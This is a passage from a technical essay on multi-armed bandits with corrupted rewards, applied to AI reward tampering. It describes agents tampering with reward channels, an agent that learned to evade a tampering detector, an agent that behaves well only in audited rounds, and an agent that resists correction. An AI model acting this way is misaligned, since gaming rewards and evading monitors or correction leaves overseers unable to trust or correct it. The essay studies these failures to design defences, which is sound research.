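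Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total corruption needed to attack UCB over T rounds to the order of √(log T) and proved that no attack on it can do much better. After one pull of an arm, this version of UCB adds a bonus of 3σ√(ln T) to the arm's average, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. If the adversary lowers that first reward by slightly more than the bonus plus the arm's lead over the target arm, UCB will almost certainly never return to the arm. With σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, the bonus is about 1.2, so one false reward per arm is enough. If the adversary does not know the number of rounds, it can make an arm look worse each time the learner returns to it.

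Attacks that need this little corruption rely on rewards that can be arbitrarily low. A single false reward does much less damage if every reward must lie between 0 and 1, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that this case needs a new analysis. Zuo also shows that attacking ε-greedy takes more corruption than attacking UCB, because ε-greedy's random exploration keeps returning to the better arm. The total corruption must then be on the order of log T, which is more than √(log T) but still tiny compared with the learner's loss.

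### Why better learners are cheaper to mislead

More generally, for any algorithm with regret R on uncorrupted data, a strong adversary with a corruption budget on the order of R can make the algorithm lose a fixed amount in most rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this by comparing two environments that look the same to the learner.

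The proof for two arms starts with a first world in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/4, arm 2 always gives 1/8, and nobody interferes. Each pull of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the learner's regret, so a learner with an expected regret of at most 100 pulls it at most 800 times on average. It therefore pulls arm 2 no more than 1,600 times in at least half of all runs.

In the second world, arm 2's true reward is 3/8, but the adversary reports 1/8 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner receives the same numbers as in the first world, so it behaves the same way. Each false report lowers the reward by 1/4, and a total budget of 400 is enough to cover these changes in at least half of all runs. In those runs, the learner loses about 125,000 points over a million rounds by staying with arm 1. An adversary that had to alter arm 2's reward in every round would need a budget of 250,000.

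If the learner's regret in the first world were 1,000 instead of 100, then by the same argument it could pull arm 2 ten times as often, and the budget would be 4,000. An algorithm achieves low regret on uncorrupted data by rarely pulling arms that look bad, and a strong adversary has to falsify only the rewards from those pulls.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) found the same relationship in games where the rewards don't have to follow fixed probabilities. The attack works on any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, and the adversary needs to know only an upper limit on that growth rate. If the target arm's reward never comes too close to zero, the adversary can leave that reward unchanged and report 0 for every other arm. The more slowly the learner's regret grows, the less the adversary has to change the rewards in total and the more often the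 learner pulls the target arm.

### What the adversary's advantage costs

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2024) measures the gap between the two kinds of adversary. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and the adversary has a budget of 100. A weak adversary that hides the good arm in every round runs out of budget after 100 rounds, and the learner loses at most 100 points in that time. A strong adversary can use its budget only when the learner pulls the good arm, so it can hide the arm for 100 pulls. A learner that tries the arms in turn pulls the good arm once every ten rounds, so the budget lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner loses 900 points.

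Wang and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a worst-case loss on the order of KC, where K is the number of arms. If the learner knows C, elimination with widened intervals achieves this rate. An unknown C makes the problem much harder. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra regret if the learner knows C | C | KC |
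| Extra regret if it does not know C | C | KC² |
| Budget that can cause regret proportional to T | order T | order √T |

The last two entries for the strong adversary describe an algorithm whose regret on honest data is on the order of √(KT). It eliminates arms in phases that double in length, and it allows for less and less corruption in the later phases. Once the allowance falls below the true C, the algorithm may discard the best arm, but it still keeps one that is nearly as good. The KC² term accounts for the resulting loss.

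In a game of a million rounds, an adversary could therefore ruin this algorithm with a budget on the order of 1,000. Designers can get more protection by accepting higher regret on honest data. Wang and colleagues give another algorithm, whose regret is on the order of √(KC)·T^(2/3). Ignoring the factor for the number of arms, it loses on the order of 10,000 points even when C is 1, but an adversary needs a budget on the order of 10,000 to ruin it.

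Some such trade-off is unavoidable when C is unknown. If an algorithm has only logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data, a corruption budget on the order of log T can make it fail badly. It therefore cannot also limit the extra loss to C, C² or any other fixed power of C.

### Why random choice stops helping

Random choice was the main defence against weak adversaries. In layered arm elimination, for example, it protects the slow copy from most of the false rewards. But once the fast copy has discarded arm A, any pull of A must come from the slow copy. A strong adversary can recognise these pulls and falsify only their rewards.

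Suppose the slow copy gets 1,000 turns in 100,000 rounds and pulls A in half of those turns. A strong adversary can cancel the payouts from those 500 pulls with a budget of about 350. A weak adversary would have to cancel A's payouts in all 100,000 rounds, which takes a budget of about 70,000. A strong adversary can target BARBAR's occasional pulls of bad-looking arms in the same way, and Wang and colleagues conclude that neither defence works against such an adversary.

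Algorithms that correct for their own random choices can make the damage worse. If a learner draws an arm in one round out of a hundred, it may multiply the reward it sees by 100 to make up for the rounds in which it saw nothing. If a weak adversary adds 1 to that arm's reward in some round, the learner's estimate of the arm's total reward has a 1 per cent chance of rising by 100, so it rises by 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the arm and then raise the estimate by 100 with one unit of budget.

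*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives a way to control this amplification in linear bandits, where each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its d known features. The learner does not know the weights, and in the paper's version an adversary may also change them from round to round.

The algorithm gives each arm a *radius*, which limits how far one observation can move that arm's estimate, whichever arm the learner has drawn. The radii can grow but never shrink. The algorithm also gives a bonus to arms with large radii, because an adversary could have distorted their estimates the most. This bonus is large enough to offset the possible distortion.

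The resulting regret is on the order of d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms, which matches the known lower bound. The best earlier result, from Liu and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. With 25 features and a million rounds, the first term falls from 125,000 to 25,000. The corruption term for a weak adversary is √d·C, so with 25 features a strong adversary can still do about five times as much damage per unit of budget. Di and Gu's learner must know C, and for general sets of actions it takes too much computation to be practical.

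### When the learner is the source

In tampering, the agent's own action often directly causes the false reward. Suppose honest work has an observed and true reward of 0.7, while tampering has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Bounds for weak adversaries are useless here, as with the shower that the robot never enters, because they count false rewards that the agent never collects. The strong adversary's budget counts only the rounds in which the agent tampers, so a useful guarantee would have to come from theorems about strong adversaries.

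Randomising does not help the designers either. It works against a weak adversary because the adversary has to guess what the learner will do, but here the corruption depends on what the learner actually does. If the agent tries tampering in a random 1 per cent of rounds, the false reward arrives in exactly those rounds. An algorithm that corrects for its random choices would count each false reward as 100 points.

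Some tampering has delayed effects, so it fits the weak-adversary model better. If a robot rewires its sensor on Monday and every reading on Tuesday is wrong, Tuesday's errors do not depend on where the robot goes that day. The theorems about weak adversaries therefore still apply if the total corruption is small enough.

A better learner may also take up tampering faster. Ma and Zhou point out that running an algorithm on altered rewards is equivalent to running it in a world where those rewards are real, so its usual guarantee applies to the altered rewards. In the example above, a round of honest work earns 0.3 less observed reward than a round of tampering. A learner whose regret in observed reward is at most 300 will therefore work honestly in at most 1,000 rounds, however long the game lasts.

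One objection is that a fixed fault, such as the shower, gives every visitor the same reading, and its false readings are not timed to do the most harm. This difference is real, and some faults fit the weak model well, such as a software bug that scrambles every reading for an hour.

But a fault that affects only one action or place can corrupt rewards as an adversary would, even though it doesn't react to the learner's choice. The adversary in the two-world proof uses the rule of reporting 1/8 whenever the learner pulls arm 2, and a sensor stuck at 1/8 on that arm would have the same effect. Ma and Zhou's adversary can also fix its rule before the game starts.

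Tampering also differs from the attacks that need little corruption, which *lower* the rewards of arms that the adversary wants the learner to avoid. The adversary in those attacks intervenes less and less often as the attack succeeds. Jun and colleagues also consider raising the target arm's reward instead, but they reject this as inefficient because the adversary would have to intervene in nearly every round and the total corruption would be proportional to T.

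A tampering agent raises its own reward and keeps returning to where the reward is raised. If the robot spends 10,000 rounds in a shower with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, the total corruption is 10,000 by either way of counting. The attacks that need little corruption are a better model of a sensor stuck at zero in the best room of the house. The robot would try that room a few hundred times and then mostly avoid it, so a small amount of corruption could cause a large and lasting loss. But an agent that seeks high readings would have no reason to cause such a fault itself.

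## Whether the total corruption is limited

Every guarantee for corrupted bandits depends on C, the total size of the alterations to the rewards. Click fraud is limited because bots cost money and platforms block them. Tampering may have no such limit, because an agent that has found a way to raise its reward can use it in every round until somebody stops it.

Consider a game of 10,000 rounds with three arms. Two of them stand for honest work, and the third tampers with the reward channel:

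| Arm | Average true reward | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tampering | 0 | 1 |

A learner does best by pulling A every time, and it can lose at most 0.8 points per round, or 8,000 in total.

### The size of C when the agent tampers

Under the weak-adversary definition, C is 10,000, because the tampering arm's reading is wrong by 1 in every round, even if the learner never pulls that arm. The best bound then allows a loss on the order of 10,000 points, which is more than the learner can lose in this game.

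Under the strong adversary's way of counting, C is the number of times the learner pulls the tampering arm, so the learner's own choices determine C. If the learner knows C, its extra loss is at most on the order of KC, or three points per tampering pull. Each tampering pull loses only 0.8 points, so a learner that always tampers loses 8,000 points, well within the bound of 30,000. If the learner does not know C, the bound is KC², which exceeds that 8,000-point loss after 52 tampering pulls. Wang and colleagues note that a loss proportional to T follows trivially once KC reaches T, which happens here after about 3,330 tampering pulls.

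Nor can designers solve the problem by choosing a figure for C beforehand. The recent bound from Di and Gu assumes that they can supply one, but here they would have to know how often the agent is going to tamper. If the averages are near their expected values, arm elimination behaves as follows:

- With ordinary confidence intervals, it discards B after about 295 pulls of each arm and A after about 1,840. It then tampers for the rest of the game and loses about 6,380 points.
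- With intervals wide enough for C = 100, it discards A after about 3,560 pulls, around round 8,040. The wider intervals only postpone the mistake.
- With intervals wide enough for C = 1,000, it has discarded nothing by the end of the game. It has pulled each arm about 3,330 times and loses about 3,670 points.

### Two worlds with the same readings

A better algorithm cannot avoid this problem. The argument below follows from the standard definitions of regret and is not a published theorem about tampering.

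Imagine an honest world in which the third arm really pays 1. The readings from all three arms are the same as in the tampering world, so any learner makes the same choices in both, or the same random choices with the same probabilities. Let N_A, N_B and N_X be the average numbers of times it pulls A, B and the third arm. Its regret is

- 0.2·N_A + 0.5·N_B in the honest world, and
- 0.8·N_X + 0.3·N_B in the tampering world.

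Let R be the regret in the honest world. Every pull of A or B adds at least 0.2 to it, so the learner pulls those two arms at most 5R times. It pulls the third arm in all the other rounds, at least T − 5R of them. Its regret in the tampering world is therefore at least

0.8 · (T − 5R) = 0.8T − 4R.

A learner with a regret of 200 in the honest world would lose at least 7,200 of a possible 8,000 points in the tampering world. Over a million rounds, with the same R, it would lose at least 799,200 of 800,000. Any learner whose regret in the honest world grows more slowly than T must lose about 0.8T points in the tampering world. Designers normally look for this slow growth in a bandit algorithm.

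Designers can reduce the loss in one world by accepting a larger loss in the other. A learner that always pulls A loses nothing in the tampering world and 2,000 points in the honest one. If it pulls the third arm a fifth of the time and A otherwise, it loses 1,600 points in either world, and the inequality implies that no learner can guarantee a smaller loss. But a learner can hedge like this only if it knows which arm's reading might be false. The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem but considers only one false reading instead of every possible kind of corruption.

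### What a cap on corruption changes

Now suppose that C can be at most 100. The tampering arm can show 1 for its first 100 pulls, but after that it must show its true value of 0. Its average falls to 0.5 after 200 pulls and to a third after 300. Ordinary arm elimination discards it after about 316 pulls, losing about 253 points. Had the arm shown 0 from the start, the learner would have discarded it after about 115 pulls, so the false readings account for about 160 of the lost points. A longer game would increase that loss only slightly.

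*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) shows that a cap on each agent's tampering may protect less than it seems to. If N agents pool their data and each learns from all of it, one altered observation does N times the damage. A hundred false rewards shared among a thousand copies of an agent could do as much total harm as 100,000 false rewards that the copies encountered separately.

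A cap can also make tampering detectable. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that looks for changes in an arm's rewards over time. The learner keeps every running average for the arm, with an interval around each. If no single value lies inside all the intervals, the learner concludes that someone has tampered with the rewards. With a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the test would detect tampering with the capped arm at about its 190th pull, when its average has fallen too far from its early readings of 1. It would never detect tampering with the uncapped arm, because that arm's average never changes.

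### Arms that inflate their own rewards

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies bandit arms that closely resemble the tampering arm. The arms represent businesses that try to make a recommendation system choose them more often. A restaurant, for example, may give customers discounts so that they rate it more highly. Each arm i can change its reward whenever the learner pulls it, but its changes over the whole game can add up to at most B_i.

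Three standard algorithms withstand this without modification. They are UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which chooses arms according to random draws from its current beliefs about their rewards. For UCB, the regret from each worse arm is at most

max{3B_i, 81σ² · ln T / Δ_i} + 1 + 3Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the arm's gap and σ measures the noise, which is at most 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. In the capped game, the tampering arm has a budget of 100 and a gap of 0.8, so its share of the regret is at most about 303 points.

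The main term again follows from the fact that a budget of B can move the average of n pulls by at most B/n. Once n reaches 3B divided by the gap, the inflation is at most a third of the gap, which is too small to hide the arm's true quality. For the capped tampering arm this takes 375 pulls, and each pull loses 0.8 points, which gives the 300 in the bound.

This result is far better than those for attacks that lower the best arm's reward, where a budget on the order of log T can ruin UCB. It is better because Feng and colleagues assume nobody lowers the best arm's reward. UCB therefore keeps trying the best arm, and each further pull of an inflated arm spreads that arm's budget over more pulls. The uncapped tampering arm also inflates only itself, so it meets every condition of the theorem except the budget. It raises its reading by 1 on every pull, so B/n never falls below 1 and the inflation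 never becomes small, as the calculation requires.

The bound holds however the arms spend their budgets, so their motives don't affect it. Against UCB, an arm does best to spend its whole budget on its first pull. If rewards cannot exceed 1, it does best to report 1 until the budget runs out, just as the capped arm does. Feng and colleagues also ran simulations of 10,000 rounds with three arms whose true means were 5, 8 and 10. Regret grew roughly in proportion to the total budget of the two worse arms, and Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. When each of those arms had a budget of 100, the regret curve eventually flattened because the budget was fixed.

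A limit on each report can replace the budget on total corruption. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies arms that can keep part of a reward for themselves but cannot report more than they earned. The paper gives payments and rules under which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no arm gains by being the only one to change its behaviour. The learner then does about as well as it would with the second-best arm. Under this restriction the tampering arm would be harmless, since it earns 0 and could report only 0. But the restriction assumes that the reward channel already prevents arms from reporting unearned reward, which is the problem to be solved.

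Another option is to punish dishonest arms. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) analyses arms that misreport their features to attract more pulls, and gives a mechanism that makes honesty approximately an equilibrium. Some manipulation still seems unavoidable without strong assumptions about the noise, because an honest and a dishonest environment can produce indistinguishable data. Punishment also fits tampering poorly, because a tampering action has no interests of its own, unlike a restaurant that loses business if the platform drops it. The learner gains the observed reward from choosing that action.

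### Errors in every round

Some bandit models do allow an error that never stops. A linear bandit is *misspecified* if an arm's true mean can differ by up to ε from the best linear prediction based on its d features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an elimination algorithm whose regret, leaving out logarithms, is on the order of

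√(dT) + ε·√d·T.

The second term grows in proportion to T. With 25 features and ε = 0.01, it is 0.05 points per round, or 500 points over 10,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a lower bound under which a learner that knows only that no error exceeds ε cannot avoid some loss on the order of εT. The second term also appears in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), which extends such guarantees to problems where each round's options depend on those in the previous round.

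A small permanent error may be tolerable, but tampering errors are large. In the three-arm game ε is 1, and the bound again exceeds the most that a learner can lose. Misspecification is also easier to overcome in one respect, because the learner observes uncorrupted rewards and only its formula for predicting them is wrong. With enough rounds to try every arm many times, it could ignore the formula and measure each arm directly. Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound applies when there are about as many arms as rounds, where the learner cannot do this. Direct measurement does not work for a tampering arm, because its observed rewards stay misleading however many times the learner pulls it.

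Permanent errors do little harm if they are small compared with the gaps. Liu and colleagues study misspecification in which the error on each arm is at most ρ times its gap, so that the best arm has no error and only clearly worse arms can have large ones. Errors then grow only as fast as the learner's own mistakes. If the error is at most a tenth of the gap, the total corruption the learner meets is at most a tenth of its regret. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most R₀ + 3C, where R₀ is its bound without corruption. Then

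regret ≤ R₀ + 0.3 · regret,

so regret is at most about 1.43·R₀, however long the game lasts. In linear bandits, Liu and colleagues prove that regret on the order of d√T is possible if ρ is below a constant divided by √d. For ρ much above 1/√d, they show that no algorithm can in general keep regret from growing in proportion to T.

For the tampering arm, the error is 1 and the gap is 0.8, so ρ is 1.25. The inequality becomes regret ≤ R₀ + 3.75 · regret, which is true of any learner.

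The threshold is easier to see with only a few arms and no features. If ρ is below 1, A still has the highest average reading, and the learner can find it. Suppose the tampering arm showed 0.5 instead of 1. Its reading would always be wrong by 0.5, so by the weak adversary's count C would reach 500,000 in a million rounds. But elimination would discard the arm after about 1,230 pulls and lose only about 980 points on it. A limit on the total is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The uncapped case is hopeless because the false reading is both permanent and higher than any reading the agent can get without tampering, and an agent that looks for the highest reading will tend to find such errors.

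### When one act has lasting effects

So far the agent has had to tamper again in every round. An agent that installs a false update, like the one Everitt and colleagues imagined in 2021, tampers only once. Suppose every arm shows a reward of 1 from then on. A, B and the tampering arm now look the same, and a learner that chooses among them at random loses about 0.37 points per round. The total corruption keeps growing without any further tampering. Algorithms such as BARBAR recover from an attack by collecting clean data afterwards, but here no clean data ever arrive.

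In an ordinary bandit, pulling an arm does not change the later rewards of any arm. An adversary that reacts to earlier choices can imitate such changes, but this makes the usual definition of regret misleading. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, illustrate this with an adversary that reacts only to the learner's first action. If the learner starts with a particular action, it suffers a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise its loss is always 0.

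Standard regret is zero in both cases, because it compares the learner with another action while holding the earlier choices fixed. After the fatal first move, every action is equally bad, so the learner seems to have done as well as possible. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's result with what it would have got by following the alternative from the start. If the learner makes the fatal move with probability p, its policy regret is about p·T. Every learner has some first action that it takes with positive probability, and an adversary can make that action the fatal one. So no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T.

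If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, however, learning becomes possible when the learner repeats each choice for a block of rounds and updates only on the block's average. With m = 10 and blocks of 100 rounds, choices from earlier blocks can affect at most a tenth of each block. For the standard algorithm EXP3, the resulting policy regret is on the order of T^(2/3).

This remedy suits temporary corruption, such as a camera that takes ten rounds to refocus after the robot bumps into it. It does not help with a rewritten reward function, because nothing makes the change wear off. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes its real losses, but an agent that has rewritten its reward function has damaged the readings it would need to discover the mistake.

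### When a limit is reasonable

A limit on C is a sensible assumption for many accidental faults. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less attractive while there is construction next door. The distortion ends when the construction does, and most of the restaurant's ratings come from ordinary days. A sensor fault that engineers repair within 100 rounds can contribute at most 100 to C. But the fault in the shower would be permanent if nobody waterproofed the robot.

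People can limit C by logging access to the reward channel and reviewing the log. If they inspect it every 100 rounds, recognise any tampering and permanently block the method used, each method adds at most 100 to C, and twenty methods add at most 2,000. If each inspection has only a 10 per cent chance of catching a method in use, the agent can use that method for about 1,000 rounds on average. C therefore depends on how many methods the agent can find and how well it hides them, and both are likely to increase with its abilities.

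Human correction limits the total corruption only while the agent can still be corrected. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent that walked around the user to keep its reward function removed this limit. Designers who rely on correction are making an assumption about the agent as well as its surroundings, so they need something like the designs that remove the agent's incentive to resist correction.

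Correction after the event is also too late if the damage is permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent consult a mentor before it acts and apply the advice to similar situations. They prove, under standard assumptions for this kind of learning, that the agent's regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than T, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The agent can therefore become largely self-sufficient without first trying every dangerous action. To apply this to tampering, the mentor would have to recognise the dangerous act, and the agent would have to be unable to corrupt the advice.

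## Whether any evidence about the true reward can be trusted

A robot that goes back to the shower to check a false reward reading gets the same reading again. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy in their 2017 paper is decoupled feedback, which lets the robot learn about the shower's reward while it is in the kitchen.

### Judging one room from another

In the decoupled model, an agent in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading of that state's reward. The reading is blank if nothing in s gives information about s′. The corruption depends on the agent's current state, whichever state the reading is about. As before, safe states never give false readings, and at most q of the other states are corrupt.

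An example with two states shows the difference this makes. Rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair lists the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require false readings from both states, which breaks the limit. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

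By the general theorem, an agent can learn every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can get a reading of each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. The proof uses a majority vote. If q is 2 and five states give readings of the shower, at most two of the readings are wrong. The other three are correct, so they agree and form a majority. An agent that moves at random eventually collects all the readings it needs.

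The agent that aims for true reward then does well. In the earlier example with ten rooms and two false readings, it could lose 0.9 per round forever. If it could learn about all ten rooms from each room, its average loss per round would fall to zero. The proof allows up to 400,000 rounds for collecting the readings in a house like this, although random wandering would take only about 520 on average. The bound grows exponentially with the time it takes to get from one state to another, so it is little use for estimating learning speed in a large environment.

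Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare sources of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails as soon as one state is corrupt, because the agent can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward from a person's actions. Those actions mostly give information about places that are easy to reach from where the person is, so many states may be observed from too few others. Stories do better, because the agent can hear a story about almost any situation almost anywhere. Careful human evaluation also meets the condition if the agent can ask about any situation from the safety of the laboratory. The paper recommends combining sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents.

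These conclusions apply to faulty sensors. But if a human evaluator wrongly believes that the shower is the best room, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote will confirm it. The paper acknowledges that human misjudgements need different assumptions.

Tampering causes a similar problem. If the robot can rewire its sensor in any of n rooms, each room again has a corrupt version, so n of the 2n states are corrupt. The theorem then requires more than 2n observers, but only 2n exist. A safe state would still be enough, but only if the robot cannot also alter the information it receives there.

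### Asking about an action the agent does not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built the same idea into a practical training method. A supervisor rates actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the immediate rating. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
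2. It takes the first action, which may corrupt the rating channel.
3. The supervisor rates the second action, and the agent receives that rating through the channel.
4. The update changes the probability of the second action.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 0.7 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 1 to whatever rating the agent receives. The agent tampers 10 per cent of the time. These are the ratings it can observe:

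| | Asks about honest work | Asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.7 | 0 |
| Tampers | 1.7 | 1 |

An ordinary agent gets ratings only for what it does, so it compares 0.7 for work with 1 for tampering. Under the earlier policy-gradient formula, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the log-odds of tampering rise by an average of 0.027 per step. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the ratings of both queries equally, to an average of 0.8 for work and 0.1 for tampering. The log-odds therefore fall by an average of 0.063 per step, the same amount as with an incorruptible channel.

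In general, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating, and c the amount that the action taken adds to the rating. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second factor is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total amount. The corruption therefore cancels on average, though a large c still makes individual updates noisy.

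Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, the simulated world in which Kumar and colleagues stored rewards in movable blocks. The task was again to collect apples, and an episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward and a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
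| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. But most of the fall, from 78 to 18 per cent, came from approval without decoupling. This is because a short-sighted agent, like the adviser-trained one described earlier, tampers only when it comes across a block. The paper warns that short-sightedness may help less in tasks where the best route leads past opportunities to tamper. *MONA*, or *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), later used the same combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval against reward hacking that takes several steps.

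The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46 per cent of episodes.

These results came from favourable conditions. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, whereas a human supervisor would have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings.

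Some violations do little harm. If tampering sets every rating to 1, the averages in the example become 0.73 for work and 0.1 for tampering, and training still favours work. An action that raises only its own rating is dangerous, as when an assistant's flattery persuades its user that flattery is good. Suppose tampering adds B to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of work. At a tampering rate of 10 per cent, the average rating of tampering is 0.1 × B, so training favours tampering only if B exceeds 7. At a rate of 80 per cent, a B of 1 is enough. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling works while such actions are rare, but they have not proved it.

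### A few trusted checks

Designers can also check some of the agent's rewards by a route that it cannot affect. In the three-arm example, arm A is worth 0.8 on average, while the tampering arm shows 1 and is worth 0. Suppose an auditor measures the true reward on n pulls of one arm. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of these measurements misses the true mean by ε or more:

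P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

The true means differ by 0.8, so errors below 0.4 on each arm cannot reverse their order. To make the right-hand side 0.01 when ε is 0.4, the auditor needs

n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.4²) ≈ 5.30 / 0.32 ≈ 16.6.

Seventeen audited pulls of each arm are therefore enough, with 99 per cent confidence in each average. No number of unaudited pulls would be enough, because the readings would be the same if the third arm's true reward were 1. Smaller gaps take more audits. Telling A from B, whose true reward is 0.5, takes 118 audits of each.

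Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned such checks into an algorithm, Secure-ETC, in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. Secure-ETC audits every pull until it has identified the best arm with at most a 1/T chance of error. From then on, it pulls only that arm and ignores all further readings. Its regret is logarithmic even if an adversary falsifies every unaudited reward. The number of audits grows only like log T, and in general no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret with fewer. The auditor needs 34 checks of each arm to limit the chance of confusing A with the tampering arm to one in 10,000, and 48 to limit it to one in a million.

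Another of their theorems seems less encouraging. With at most N audits and an unlimited adversary, the worst-case regret is at least on the order of T·√(K/N), which grows in proportion to T if N is fixed. But in the worst case, the arms are so similar that N audits are too few to distinguish them. Tampering that loses 0.8 points a round is much easier to identify.

Audits can also help when corruption is limited. Against a weak adversary, Rangi and colleagues use N audits over T rounds to limit the loss from an amount of corruption C to the order of C or T/√N, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. With 10,000 audits in a million rounds, that loss stays on the order of 10,000 points however large C is. Without audits, every learner's loss must grow in proportion to C.

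### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that must give up a fixed number of points each time it sees its reward. Its best strategy is to do this for some number of rounds and then stop for good, because a round in which it doesn't see the reward leaves it with the same information and less time to use it. Counting the points given up, its worst-case regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T in an ordinary bandit. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 points instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

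The difference arises when arms are similar, because an ordinary learner loses very little each time it tries an arm that is almost as good as the best, while a learner that buys observations pays the full price for each one. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the lower bound to problems with d kinds of situation, where this part of the loss is on the order of (cKd)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if each observation has price c. Multiplying the price by eight only doubles this part of the loss, because the learner can buy fewer observations.

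Stopping audits for good is harder to justify when the danger is tampering. A learner that has committed to arm A ignores later readings, so false ones can't affect its choice. But an agent that keeps learning from unaudited rewards may discover a new way to tamper after the last audit.

In some models, the agent's actions determine whether it sees a reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a button that turns monitoring on but reduces the agent's reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) deals with rewards that the agent can never see. Its algorithm tries to observe every reward it can and assumes the worst about the rest. In the paper's illustration, the agent can move up to reach some gold bars or left to reach something it will never see. It assumes there is a snake on the left and takes the gold, although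 there might be a more valuable treasure chest on the left.

This caution would suit an agent that can disable its own auditor, because any action that nobody could check would count as worthless. It would also stop the agent from doing useful things that are hard to check. The model assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, so designers would first have to discard every reading that might be false.

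### Audits that the agent can influence or recognise

In the models of Rangi and Krueger, the learner decides when to check the reward. This suits a learner designed to learn the true reward, but an agent that maximizes observed reward has no reason to request an audit that would lower it. Designers would therefore have to decide when to audit such an agent.

They would also have to protect the auditor from tampering. Suppose tampering fools the auditor half the time, so that the tampering arm's audited average is 0.5. Arm A still has the higher audited average, but telling the two apart now takes 118 audits of each arm instead of 17. If tampering fools the auditor more than 80 per cent of the time, the tampering arm has the higher audited average, and further audits make the learner more confident in the wrong arm.

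An honest auditor can fail too, if the agent can tell which rounds are audited. Suppose audits cover 1 per cent of rounds, and the agent pulls arm A when audited and tampers otherwise. Every audit is accurate, and the audited average is 0.8, the same as for an agent that always pulls arm A. But over all rounds, the agent's average true reward is 0.008, while its average observed reward is 0.998. Hoeffding's inequality does not help here, because the audited rounds are not a representative sample of the agent's behaviour.

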